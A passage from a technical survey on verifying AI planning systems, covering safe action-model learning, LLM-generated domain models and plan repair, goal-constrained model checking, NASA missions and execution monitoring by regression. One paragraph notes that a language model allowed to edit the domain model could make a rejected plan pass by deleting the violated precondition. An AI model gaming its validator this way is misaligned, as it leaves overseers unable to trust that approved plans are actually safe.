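| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 130 |

The planner and checker needed between one and eight rounds, and the advantage could shrink on problems that require hundreds. The same researchers produced both the algorithms and the test problems. Results also get worse quickly as κ grows, and neither algorithm solved any of the factory problems at κ = 5.

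Both algorithms are sound and will eventually find a plan if there is one, but these guarantees cover only behaviours within the limit κ. Panjkovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that engineers can work out a sufficient κ for a given platform. The method doesn't yet handle continuous quantities in the platform, so it could not track the drone's battery. The qualification problem also remains, because the timed automaton is another model and may leave out behaviours too.

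### Planning with an incomplete model

Engineers often know which parts of a model they are unsure about. If they don't know whether the camera needs daylight or whether the drone can fly below freezing, there are four possible domain models. The three-action plan is valid in all four at noon in summer, but on a warm night it is valid only in the two where the camera works in the dark. A cautious planner accepts only plans that are valid in every possible model. With many doubts, this takes a lot of computation, because each one doubles the number of models.

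*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) reduces the set of possible models to two extremes. The pessimistic model includes every precondition that the evidence has not ruled out, so any plan it permits will work, but it often excludes other plans that would work too. The optimistic model includes as few restrictions as the evidence allows, so its plans may fail, but it always has a plan if one exists in reality. If the pessimistic model has a plan, a system with both models can use it. If even the optimistic model has none, the task is impossible. If only the optimistic model has a plan, the system needs more evidence. With enough examples, the two models become the same.

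### Learning preconditions from successful runs

The pessimistic approach goes back to *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017). The method needs only records of successful runs, with the state before and after each action. It first assumes that everything true before an action is a precondition, then removes a condition when the action succeeds without it.

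For example, the drone's logs may record whether there was daylight, free memory, light wind and a free landing pad when it took each photograph. On the first flight all four were true, so the learned precondition contains all four. On the second flight the wind was strong, so light wind drops out. On the third, another aircraft occupied the pad, so the free pad drops out too, leaving daylight and free memory. If the camera needs daylight, no successful run will remove that condition.

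The method treats a fact as an effect if it changed during the action. It can miss effects this way, but this doesn't make the learned model's predictions wrong. For example, if taking a photograph also switches on a lamp, but the lamp was already on in every log, the model lacks this effect. However, its preconditions for the action include the lamp being on, so it predicts the right state whenever those preconditions are met.

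Stern and Juba prove that the resulting model is *safe*: whenever it permits an action, the real system permits it as well, and both lead to the same state. Every plan that is valid in the learned model is therefore valid in reality. The price is completeness, but they show that the planner rarely misses an existing plan once the number of recorded runs, m, satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ)),

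where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values that a variable can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then solves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the solvable problems. For three actions, 20 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.05, about 2,240 flights are enough.

This figure assumes that future missions resemble the recorded ones, but safety does not depend on that. If the missions change, the planner will fail to find a plan more often, but the plans it does find will still work. Even a model learned from no flights is safe, because it permits no actions.

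The proof also assumes that each action always has the same effects, that the logs record every relevant variable correctly, and that preconditions only require certain variables to have certain values. The drone's battery violates the last assumption, because taking a photograph requires at least 10 units of charge, not one particular value. Suppose the logs store the charge as a number, and the drone has taken photographs at 70 units and at 65. Because the two values differ, the method removes the charge from the precondition, and the learned model permits a photograph with an empty battery. Recording "at least 10 units" as a yes-or-no variable solves this, but somebody must already know the threshold. The method also cannot learn a precondition about ice if the logs do not record ice, however many flights they cover.

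The original method has to learn how to photograph each tower separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) removes this limitation by learning one general action that applies to any tower, so the number of runs needed no longer depends on the number of objects. In experiments on twelve competition domains, the method recovered the real model from at most two runs. These domains satisfy the method's assumptions. Juba and colleagues consider those assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors, but an outdoor drone is less likely to satisfy them.

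Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the safety guarantee to actions whose effects depend on the state. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) covers logs that show only part of the state, using statistical methods to estimate which model fits them. A good fit is useful evidence but weaker than a proof that every plan will work. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a method that tolerates noisy observations and chooses informative actions to try. Stern and Juba rule out such exploration because an exploratory action may fail.

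### Preconditions written by language models

Large language models can write a domain model from a description in ordinary language. Researchers score the result by comparing its preconditions and effects with those of a reference model. *Precision* is the share of the generated items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct items that were generated. F1 is their harmonic mean and weights them equally, although the errors they measure have different consequences. An extra precondition lowers precision and usually blocks a plan, while a missing one lowers recall and may let a dangerous plan through.

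*Text2World* (2025) tested language models on hundreds of domains and found that even the best had limited ability. *Agent2World* (2025) later reported an F1 of 69.6%, compared with 60.1% for a method from *Text2World*. Training a small language model on *Agent2World*'s data raised the share of usable files by 16.9 percentage points, but F1 by only 6.4. A file counts as usable if a program can read and validate it, even if its preconditions are wrong.

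*SPAR* (2025) uses language models to write domain models for aerial robots. It counts and corrects several types of syntax error, such as wrongly formatted conditions and clashing names. Most of these errors occurred in the more complex domains. Software can detect them automatically, unlike a missing precondition.

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) studied whether language models can repair a faulty domain model. They used twelve competition domains in which preconditions and effects had been added or removed at random. Each domain came with test plans, some that must work and some that must fail at a particular action. They compared the language models with a conventional program that looks for the smallest set of changes that passes every test.

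| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 69% | 41% | 49% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 93% | 83% | 87% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 85% | 83% | 82% | 92% |

The conventional program passed every test but found only 41% of the true corrections on average. Many wrong domain models pass too, so passing a set of tests is weak evidence that a model is right. The language models came closer to the original domains, probably because names such as "load" or "at" suggest what an action requires. But in one domain, the card game Thoughtful, both settings passed only 6% of the tests.

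Without extra reasoning effort or access to the tests, the best F1 rose from 53% among models released in 2025 to 85% among those from 2026. However, the domains are public, so the language models may have seen them in training, and the experiment included only one run per domain. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank plausible repairs and a conventional program ensure that the chosen repair passes every test, but they have not yet built such a system.

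## Checking models and plans before execution

The tests in Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's study ran each domain model on a limited set of plans, so a wrong model could pass all of them. Model checking covers every sequence of actions a domain model allows from a given start state. It makes sense to focus on domain models because they contain most of the errors in planning systems, according to Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*. The planning engine stays largely the same from one application to the next.

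### Searching a model for a counterexample

A model checker works on states and transitions, so an engineer first has to translate the domain model into that form. Each action becomes a transition with a guard (the action's precondition) and an update (its effects). The drone's model has three transitions: fly out, take a photograph and fly back. The drone's charge changes in steps of 10 units, so there are at most 11 charge levels, 2 locations and 2 photograph states (taken or not), which gives at most 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 states.

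Next, the engineer states a safety property. Many model checkers use *linear temporal logic*, in which G p means that p holds in every state of a run and F p means that it holds in at least one. For the drone, the property could be G p, where p is "the charge is at least 20 units".

The program then searches for a state in which p is false. A breadth-first search examines every state the drone can reach with one action, then with two, and so on.

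| Number of actions | States reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | base, 100 units |
| 1 | tower, 70 units |
| 2 | tower, 60 units, with photograph; base, 40 units |
| 3 | tower, 50 units, with photograph; base, 30 units, with photograph; tower, 10 units |

The last state breaks the property, so the model checker stops and returns a *counterexample*, the sequence of actions that leads to that state: fly out, fly back, fly out. If the search had covered every reachable state without finding a counterexample, it would have proved the property for this model and start state.

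Real models have far too many states for such a table. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, call it somewhat futile to verify the whole space that a planner searches. But a model checker usually checks one property at a time, so it can merge states whose differences don't affect that property. The drone's charge does not depend on whether the photograph exists, so leaving out that variable cannot hide a violation, and it halves the number of states to 22.

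### Counterexamples that no planner would return

The sequence "fly out, fly back, fly out" leaves the drone at the tower with 10 units and no photograph. The drone cannot get home from there, so a sound planner given the goal of photographing the tower and returning would not produce this sequence or any longer one that starts with it, but the model checker was not given that goal.

Shrinah and Eder call such a result an invalid planning counterexample. They warn that it can lead designers to restrict a model unnecessarily, which may block useful plans or introduce real errors. It can also distract engineers from counterexamples that a planner could produce. In one of their examples, a microwave oven enters an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A model checker finds this error at once, but a planner whose goal is to heat food closes the door first.

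In one study, a team used the model checker Spin to test whether a planner would always schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. Spin returned a schedule that ran those two activities first, while the buffer was still empty, which left no room for the fifth block. But any sound planner would have discarded that schedule, because its goal was to schedule all five data-producing activities.

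Goal-constrained verification looks for a sequence that breaks the property and also reaches the goal g. In temporal logic, the model checker tests

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

which is false exactly for runs that do both. Shrinah and Eder also add "the goal does not yet hold" to the guard of every transition. Otherwise the search could continue past the goal and return a violation that happens only after the plan has ended.

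A planner can also check whether every plan for a goal satisfies a safety property. The engineer gives it the original goal and requires the plan to break the property at some point. If the planner searches exhaustively and finds no such plan, every plan for the original goal satisfies the property.

Shrinah and Eder demonstrated the method on a competition domain about cave diving. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks, and each swim or photograph uses up one. The safety property is that the diver never ends up underwater, away from the entrance, with no full tank within reach.

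| What the search looked for | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The diver drowns | Enter with one tank, swim in, have no air left |
| The diver drowns, and the photograph exists | Enter with two tanks, swim in, take the photograph, have no air left |
| The diver drowns, the photograph exists and the diver surfaces, but the search may continue past the goal | Complete the dive, enter the water again, run out of air |
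| The same, but the search stops at the goal | None |

Shrinah and Eder dismiss the second counterexample too, because every legal goal in this domain includes getting the diver out of the water. But the result means that the model's safety depends on how the user words the goal. A user who asks only for a photograph gets a plan that drowns the diver. Similarly, an operator who can change a drone's goal during the flight may send it out, recall it and send it out again, which is the sequence that the first search returned. A search without a goal is more useful for such a system.

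The method may also let some false alarms through. For the drone, it returns a plan that takes three photographs and lands with 10 units. Two of the photographs are unnecessary, so Shrinah and Eder's definition excludes the plan as *redundant*, meaning that it would still reach the goal with some steps removed. The added guard doesn't block the plan, because it only blocks steps after the goal is reached and the extra photographs come before that. If the drone's planner minimizes energy, it will never return this plan, and somebody has to recognize the false alarm by hand.

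To measure the computation required, they counted the states that each search evaluated in artificial models with about a million states. When a violation was closer to the start than the goal was, the goal-constrained search evaluated more states because it had to continue from the violation to the goal. In models without violations, Spin evaluated fewer states with the goal than without it because it could stop at the goal. The planner evaluated more once the goal was over three steps away, because tracking the safety property made its model larger.

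Each goal needs its own search, but Shrinah and Eder expect that many applications have few enough goals to check them all. They translated the cave diving model into Spin's language without verifying the translation, so Spin's results hold only if the translation is correct.

### Planning with a model checker

A model checker can produce a plan if an engineer gives it the property "the drone never reaches its goal", because any counterexample is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to plan surveys for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle. The model checker, PAT, searches for a sequence that surveys several areas of seabed and ends at the recovery point. It can also find the sequence with the highest reward after accounting for energy use.

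Because planning and verification use the same model, a property proved for the model holds for every plan generated from it. Bride and colleagues verified that no plan in their example makes the vehicle hit a known obstacle, run out of battery, or surface within 3 units of distance of a hostile vessel.

The battery property is worth checking even though the model has a precondition for it. In the printed model, the vehicle may move if its remaining energy is at least the distance to the next point, but the move uses that distance multiplied by the energy needed per metre. The precondition is therefore strict enough only if a metre takes no more than one unit of energy. The check passed, so the model presumably met this condition, but a later change to the energy needed per metre could make the precondition too weak, and repeating the check would expose the error.

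Bride and colleagues measured planning times on the type of small computer installed in a customized REMUS-100. In the simpler version, PAT chose only the order of the survey areas. In the more detailed one, it also chose where to enter and leave each area.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
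| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

The vehicle cruises at 5.4 km/h, so it would travel about 436 m during the longest of these computations. Bride and colleagues consider the detailed version feasible only for fewer than three areas.

They then simulated a survey of three areas, starting with 60,000 units of energy. A strong current raised the first survey's energy use from the expected 14,400 units to 23,284. The software increased its estimates for the rest of the mission by 62%, calculated that the vehicle could not survey both remaining areas, and chose the one with the higher reward. The current then subsided. The second survey used 17,411 units instead of the revised estimate of 27,216, and the vehicle reached the recovery point.

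The battery proof relied on the energy figures in the model, so it did not protect the vehicle from the current, which made the first survey use 62% more energy than the model assumed. Replanning with new figures helped. The demonstration was a single simulated mission, with no trial at sea. PAT produced only the high-level plan, and a separate program turned it into a smooth path and steering commands. Bride and colleagues did not verify this step.

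For missions where model checking is too slow, they suggest using a faster, unverified planner to propose plans and simulating each one in the verified model. A plan that passes has the same safety guarantee as one from PAT but may not be optimal. If a plan fails, the planner must not propose it again.

### Proofs that accompany a plan

A simulation can establish a plan's validity only if the simulator is correct, and VAL's errors showed that this can't be assumed. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) attach a formal proof to each plan. Their software translates the PDDL files into the language of Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It then generates a proof that the plan leads from the start state to the goal, which Agda checks.

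The proof goes through the plan action by action. One rule applies an action whose precondition holds, another joins two consecutive steps, and the *frame rule* carries over facts that an action does not affect. In a 24-action plan for a logistics problem, 838 of the 887 rule applications used the frame rule.

This makes checking slow. Agda took about 10 seconds to check a 10-action plan, 29 seconds for the logistics plan and 42 seconds for an 11-action plan from a third domain. Hill and colleagues attribute the delay to their proof generator, which writes needlessly long proofs, and expect to shorten them.

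The stricter logic also exposed an ambiguity in PDDL. In the logistics domain, driving a car makes it true that the car is at the destination and false that it is at the starting point. If the starting point and destination are the same museum, the action makes the same fact both true and false. Some planners then treat the car as being at the museum and others treat it as not being there, while Agda rejects the plan.

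Abdulaziz and Lammich's verified validator needs only one proof, about the program itself, which covers every plan the program checks. Its users have to trust the proof checker, the compiler, the formal definition of a valid plan and any part of the program that the proof doesn't cover. Users of proof-carrying plans have to trust Agda and the translation from PDDL. If the translation changes an action, Agda may accept a correct proof about the wrong problem. An error in the proof generator is less serious, because Agda rejects faulty proofs.

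Both methods assume that the domain model is correct. Hill and colleagues can compile a verified plan into a program that runs on a robot, but their theorem assumes that the robot's software carries out each action exactly as the domain model describes.

### Remote Agent

The executive, the software that carries out a plan, can also fail when the plan has no errors. In a May 1999 experiment, a program called Remote Agent planned and controlled activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) describe how they checked parts of the program.

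Well before the flight, researchers translated part of the executive into Spin's language by hand. Spin helped them find five errors in how concurrent processes interacted. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

During the flight, Remote Agent stopped because of a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. The error was in a neighbouring part of the executive that the team had not modelled, and it followed the same pattern as one of the five errors. A process checks whether anything has changed and, if not, goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the signal arrives after the check but before the process is asleep, the signal has no effect and the process never wakes. After the flight, a second team using model checking found the error quickly.

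Testers had also run Remote Agent's planner through many scenarios, varying the conditions around a normal mission. Such tests are a poor way to find this type of deadlock because it occurs only if a signal arrives within a very short interval, so the same scenario can succeed many times before it fails. A plan validator would not have found it either, because the error was not in the plan. Model checking did find errors of this type, but only in the code that somebody had translated.

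### Earth Observing-1

The autonomous software on NASA's satellite Earth Observing-1 could, for example, detect an erupting volcano in an image and schedule further observations without waiting for instructions. Its developers relied on reviews, tests and several layers of protection. Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe the software's validation in the proceedings edited by Fox and colleagues.

A planner called CASPER scheduled activities over tens of minutes or longer. An executive called SCL expanded these activities into commands and checked conditions from second to second. The satellite's original flight software could reject dangerous commands or put the satellite into a safe state. SCL and the flight software therefore each checked what they received from the layer above.

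Engineers for each part of the satellite listed how the new software could damage it, then proposed safeguards for each layer of software. For example, an instrument might overheat if it stayed on too long. CASPER therefore planned a switch-off with every switch-on, SCL turned the instrument off if it exceeded its limit, and the flight software did the same if SCL failed.

To find errors in the models, the team had CASPER plan observations that ground staff had already planned by hand, then compared the two command sequences. If two commands appeared in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint.

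The team also generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, which keeps the two layers consistent but also copies any errors in the model. In a code sample in the paper, the comments say that an instrument's cover must be open for calibration, but the code in both layers requires it to be closed. This may be only a misprint, and the paper reports no such fault in flight. But if the code were wrong, SCL would not catch CASPER's error, because it would test for the same wrong condition.

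The tests needed a check that did not share the models' assumptions, so Cichy and colleagues built a separate safety monitor without using either model. The monitor read the actual commands and looked only for violations of the safety and operating rules.

Testing every combination of conditions, with just one normal and one failure value for each, would have required 2³⁶ test cases, or about 69 billion. At one hour per case, this would take a single computer almost eight million years. Instead, the team started from a typical mission and varied its conditions at random, mostly within the expected range but sometimes far outside it. Simulated faults could occur at any time.

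Before a version of the software could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on ordinary computers without a detected failure, a month on more realistic hardware and a week on the flight testbeds. Each test case covered a week of operations, so the minimum was 52 cases on ordinary computers but only one on the flight testbeds, the most realistic hardware. By the rule of three, even after 52 cases without a detected failure, up to about 6% of cases could still fail.

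The software began commanding observations in January 2004, and NASA later adopted it for normal operations. This is good evidence that the checks together worked well enough for this satellite. Cichy and colleagues do not report how many errors each check caught, so it is harder to say which mattered most.

### Plans written by language models

A large language model can write a plan directly from a task description, but nothing guarantees that it is valid, so researchers often pass the plan to an external validator. If the validator rejects the plan, they return the error to the language model, which writes a new version for the validator to check. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) calls the new version a repair and stresses that the language model never approves its own answer.

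VAL can supply the error message. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses it to find the first action whose precondition fails. Error messages can also vary in detail. In an example from *Structured Feedback*, a language model playing a text adventure plans to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest is already open. A minimal message states only that the second command is not allowed. A more detailed one identifies the faulty command and lists the commands that are possible instead. The paper argues that this detail turns a general rejection into a specific change that the language model can make and the validator can check.

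Some repairs do not need the language model. *GAVEL* (2026) simulates the plan on a model of the robot's surroundings. If the robot is too far away to grasp an object, the program inserts a step that moves it closer. If the object is in a closed container, the program adds steps to go to the container and open it. The language model has to try again only when the program cannot derive a repair from the action model. If a plan had the drone take the photograph at base, a program like this could correct it by inserting the flight to the tower.

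Without repair, many plans fail early. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), the first action broke the rules of the domain in 38.9% of all plans and 58.3% of invalid ones, which implies that about two thirds of the plans were invalid. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), gpt-oss-20b still had no valid plan after one repair attempt in 23% of turns, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini.

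The studies used different language models and tasks, so their results do not show that repair reduced the failure rate from two thirds to between 4% and 23%. The 2026 figures might also have been lower if the language models had been allowed more than one repair.

The language model may also contribute little to a high success rate after repair. In the 2025 study, a conventional planner completed the corrected plans. In about 60% of cases, none of the language model's actions remained, so the planner supplied the whole plan.

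Validators also accept wasteful plans. On some tasks in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, language models never produced an invalid plan, but a method that searches for plans still did 9.8 percentage points better. Some of the language models' valid plans contained extra steps or steps in a poor order. *Localizing and Correcting Errors* therefore also compares each valid plan's length with that of an optimal plan from a conventional planner.

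The word "validator" can also refer to a much weaker check. *SPIN* (2026), unrelated to the model checker, tests whether the steps of an industrial plan are numbered consecutively, depend only on earlier steps and name agents that exist. The paper states that this check does not assess whether the plan will succeed. A plan to photograph the tower from the base could pass.

### When the language model also writes the domain model

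All of this assumes that the validator has a correct domain model. If a language model writes the domain model as well as the plan, an invalid plan can pass because the domain model is wrong. For example, it might omit the precondition that the drone must be at the tower to take the photograph. A language model that is allowed to change both the plan and the domain model could also make a rejected plan pass by deleting the precondition the plan violates.

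Errors in the domain model therefore need a test that does not depend on the language model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) starts with plans that are valid in a correct reference model and uses VAL to check them against the generated one. If a plan fails, the generated model must be wrong. For example, when a plan runs but does not reach the goal, an effect may be missing or incorrect. The program sends one failure, chosen at random, back to the language model and repeats the process until all the plans pass or time runs out.

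This test can find preconditions that are too strict, but not missing ones. In the correct plan, the drone takes its photograph at the tower, so the plan passes whether or not the generated model requires the drone to be there. A test set of only valid plans therefore gives little assurance of safety. To find the omission, the test set must also include plans that should fail, as Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's did.

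### Checking commands for a Mars rover

NASA combined simulation with human review when it let a language model, Anthropic's Claude, plan two drives for the Mars rover Perseverance. Claude analysed orbital images and elevation data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote waypoints in the rover's command language. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rover drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m two days later.

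Before sending the commands, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

According to ARY News' *NASA uses Anthropic’s Claude AI to navigate Perseverance rover on Mars* (2026), the engineers also made minor adjustments to the route where they had images from the ground that Claude lacked. Geo News' *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars* mentions only one adjustment, also based on terrain information that had not gone into the plan.

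A simulation has the same limitation. Brat and Jonsson point out that a realistic testbed must itself be validated, and that field tests remain unavoidable. The rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009. A digital twin can predict such an accident only if its model of the ground includes the soft patch.

Two successful drives are also too few to estimate how often such routes would fail. The rover itself evaluated alternative routes on the way rather than following the waypoints blindly. In *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, Kuthunur describes a video that shows these alternatives as black lines.

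Engineers could examine these commands because Claude produced them on Earth, before the drive. Perseverance also has separate software, the On Board Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes it as making scheduling decisions on the spot to save time and energy. Signals take roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel each way, so engineers cannot review every such decision before the rover acts on it.

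## Monitoring whether a plan remains valid and optimal

The situation can change while a plan is under way, whatever engineers checked before the mission. *Execution monitoring* compares the states a system observes with the conditions the rest of its plan requires. Suppose the drone flies the short route to the tower, with the battery reserve as its only rule, and arrives with 63 units of charge instead of the predicted 70. Its software has to decide whether to continue.

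### Three things a monitor can check

A monitor can compare the observed state with the predicted one, check whether the next action's precondition holds, or check whether the rest of the plan would still succeed from the observed state.

In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) describe comparing states as the most common approach. For the drone, this approach would raise an alarm at 63 units, although the drone can still take its photograph, fly home and land with 23 left. Such needless alarms are common in real environments, according to Fritz, because many variables are real numbers, which rarely match a prediction exactly, and because many unexpected events have nothing to do with the task. Designers can't leave these details out of the model, because some matter in certain situations. A fixed tolerance doesn't solve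 the problem either, because how much deviation is harmless depends on the rest of the plan.

Checking only the next precondition avoids these alarms but may reveal a problem too late. Suppose the drone arrives with 58 units. Taking the photograph requires 10, so the check passes. The flight back requires 30 of the remaining 48, so the check passes again. The drone lands with 18 units, less than its reserve. Without the photograph, it would have landed with 28.

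Boutilier (2000) makes the same point with a driving example in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*. A driver who doesn't discover a traffic jam until reaching it has worse options than one who learns of it in time to take another road.

### Working backwards from the goal

A monitor could check the whole remaining plan by simulating it from the observed state, as a plan validator does. Alternatively, the planner can use *regression* before the mission, working backwards from the goal through the actions to find what must hold at each step for the rest of the plan to succeed.

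For a condition φ and an action a, let R(φ, a) be the condition that holds before a exactly when φ holds after it. For a plan ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩, let Cₙ₊₁ be the goal together with the hard constraints on the final state. The condition for starting at any earlier step i is then

Cᵢ = (precondition of aᵢ) ∧ R(Cᵢ₊₁, aᵢ),

where ∧ means "and". Any hard constraint that applies during the plan has to be added at the steps where it applies.

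The drone must end at base with the photograph and at least 20 units. The flight back uses 30 units, so the drone needs at least 50 before that flight, which already satisfies the flight's own precondition of 30. The photograph must also exist by then, because flying does not produce one. Taking the photograph uses 10 units, so the drone needs at least 60 before that action. The photograph does not have to exist before then, because the action creates it. The flight out uses another 30 units, so the drone needs at least 90 at departure.

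| Moment | Location | Photograph | Charge needed | Charge predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | base | not needed | 90 | 100 |
| Before the photograph | tower | not needed | 60 | 70 |
| Before the flight back | tower | must exist | 50 | 60 |
| At the end | base | must exist | 20 | 30 |

If the drone arrives at the tower with 63 units, the plan is still valid, because it needs only 60. With 58 units, the plan is no longer valid, and the drone has to give up the photograph. It can still return safely, because flying straight home takes only 50 units, including the reserve. Below 50 units, the drone cannot get home with its reserve intact.

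These figures assume that the flight back uses 30 units. If the drone arrived with 63 units because of a wind that also affects the return, it would land with 16, and the monitor would have approved the plan because its model was wrong.

Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007), prove that, within the model, a plan is still valid if and only if the condition obtained by regression holds. Simulating the remaining plan gives the same answer if the monitor knows the complete state, but the simulation has to be repeated after each observation. Regression does most of the computation in advance and leaves only a few comparisons to make during the flight.

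It also shows which variables matter. In a workshop version of the paper, Fritz and McIlraith point out that a system can then concentrate its sensing and fault diagnosis on the small part of the state that affects the rest of the plan. Before the flight back, for example, the drone has to check only its location, its charge and whether the photograph exists.

### Triangle tables

Roboticists used this idea long before anyone described it as regression. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS produced the plans, and PLANEX supervised their execution. At every step, PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had worked so far, which part of it was still needed, and whether the robot could carry out that part in the current state.

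To make this easy, STRIPS stored each plan in a *triangle table*. The table below shows the drone's plan in this form. It leaves out the battery, because facts in STRIPS are either true or false.

| | Start state | Fly to the tower | Take the photograph | Fly back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before flying out | at base* | | | |
| Before the photograph | | at tower* | | |
| Before flying back | | at tower* | photograph exists | |
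| Goal | | | photograph exists* | at base* |

Each column lists the facts that an action makes true, for as long as they remain true. The start state's column lists only the starting facts that some action or the goal needs. An asterisk means that the action in that row, or the goal, needs the fact.

The facts that must hold before an action are those marked in its row and all rows below it, in the columns to the left of the action's own column. Fikes and colleagues call the marked facts in this rectangle a *kernel*. The rest of the plan needs these facts and does not supply them itself. For the flight back, the kernel consists of the facts that the drone is at the tower and that the photograph exists. It does not include the drone being at base, because flying back will make that true.

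Fritz observes that a kernel is exactly the regression of the goal through the remaining actions, a connection the 1972 paper does not mention. The table can be this simple because STRIPS preconditions only require facts to be true, and an action's effects do not depend on the state. A plan that depends on a numeric quantity, such as a battery level, needs the more general regression calculation.

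PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order. If the last one is true, the robot has reached its goal and stops. Otherwise PLANEX finds the latest action whose kernel is true, executes it and tests again. If no kernel is true, the robot needs a new plan. This procedure repeats actions that failed and skips those that have become unnecessary. For example, the drone takes another photograph if the first attempt fails, and flies home if it is at the tower and the photograph already exists.

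Fikes and colleagues extend this by replacing the specific objects in a plan with variables. In an imaginary example, a robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on it to close the window. It finds that another box is already there, so PLANEX uses that box and continues with the climb. (PLANEX is also the program that could repeat an ineffective action forever.)

### Facts that follow from other facts

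Regression is harder when a domain model contains *axioms*, rules that derive some facts from others. For example, a modeller could define "the base is reachable" as true whenever at least one of several flight corridors is open. The drone's actions would then require only that the base is reachable, but a monitor would have to determine which corridors this depends on. Many combinations may be sufficient, so the exact condition can become a very long formula.

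*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) replaces this formula with a plain list of required values. If a state matches the list, the rest of the plan will succeed, but the plan would also succeed from some states that do not match. For example, if the list requires the northern corridor to be open, the monitor rejects a state in which only the southern one is open, although the drone could use it.

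They describe three ways of making the list. The simplest keeps the value of every variable that is not derived. Another keeps only the variables that can influence the derived facts an action needs. The most selective starts from that shorter list and goes through it one variable at a time, removing each one if the rest are enough to prove those facts. This method does not work if an action needs a derived fact to be false. One open corridor is enough to prove that the base is reachable, but proving that it is unreachable means checking every corridor.

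In the six test domains where the most selective method could be used, it let the monitor ignore between 25% and 73% of the underlying variables on average. The simplest method let it ignore between 0.5% and 31%.

Little and Muise then tested how often a plan could continue after an unexpected change. They simulated 10,000 executions of each problem in each of four configurations, changing one randomly chosen variable at a random step. The plan recovered if the new state matched the list for any step, because execution could continue from that step. The table shows the recovery rates in five of the eight domains.

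| Domain | Smallest problem | Largest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity network | 72% | 19% |
| Lift (Miconic) | 67% | 48% |
| Optical Telegraphs | 41% | 41% |
| Shifting maze | 41% | 0.2% |
| Sokoban | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The results for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, are so poor partly because nearly all of its variables are derived. Its first problem has 70 derived variables and only three others, so there is little to ignore.

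Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half of the time. That seems optimistic, since the average over all eight domains is 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the monitor is too strict, because some changes must have made the plan invalid, and the rates do not separate these from changes that left it valid.

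### Whether another plan has become better

A plan can remain valid but stop being optimal. Suppose the drone is about to take off when a change in the wind lowers the energy needed to fly out along the road from 35 units to 28. The direct flight still takes 30. Nothing in the drone's own plan has changed, so the checks described so far all pass, but taking the road would now save 2 units. To notice this, a monitor must also track plans the drone is not following.

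Replanning after every observation would also find the better route, but it can take too long. Fritz and McIlraith worked with soccer-playing robots that observe the field ten times a second and must decide each time whether to continue or replan. An earlier system, SHERPA, could detect when a change in action costs affected the plan, but only if the robot was still in the expected state. Fritz and McIlraith wanted a test that worked for any change.

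Their method uses what is left over from an A* search. When A* finds an optimal plan, its list still contains the partial plans that it has not explored. The planner keeps these, along with the action sequences that it rejected as impossible, because a change in the world may make them possible. Every alternative to the chosen plan begins with one of these stored sequences. Because the heuristic is admissible, the f of each sequence is a lower bound on the cost of every plan that begins with it, and the chosen plan is optimal if it costs no more than any of these bounds. (Certificates of optimality rely on lower bounds in a similar way.)

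For each step of the plan, the planner stores

- the condition under which the rest of the plan is valid;
- a formula that gives the plan's cost from the current state, and its predicted value;
- for each alternative, the condition under which it is possible and a formula for its lower bound, again with their predicted values.

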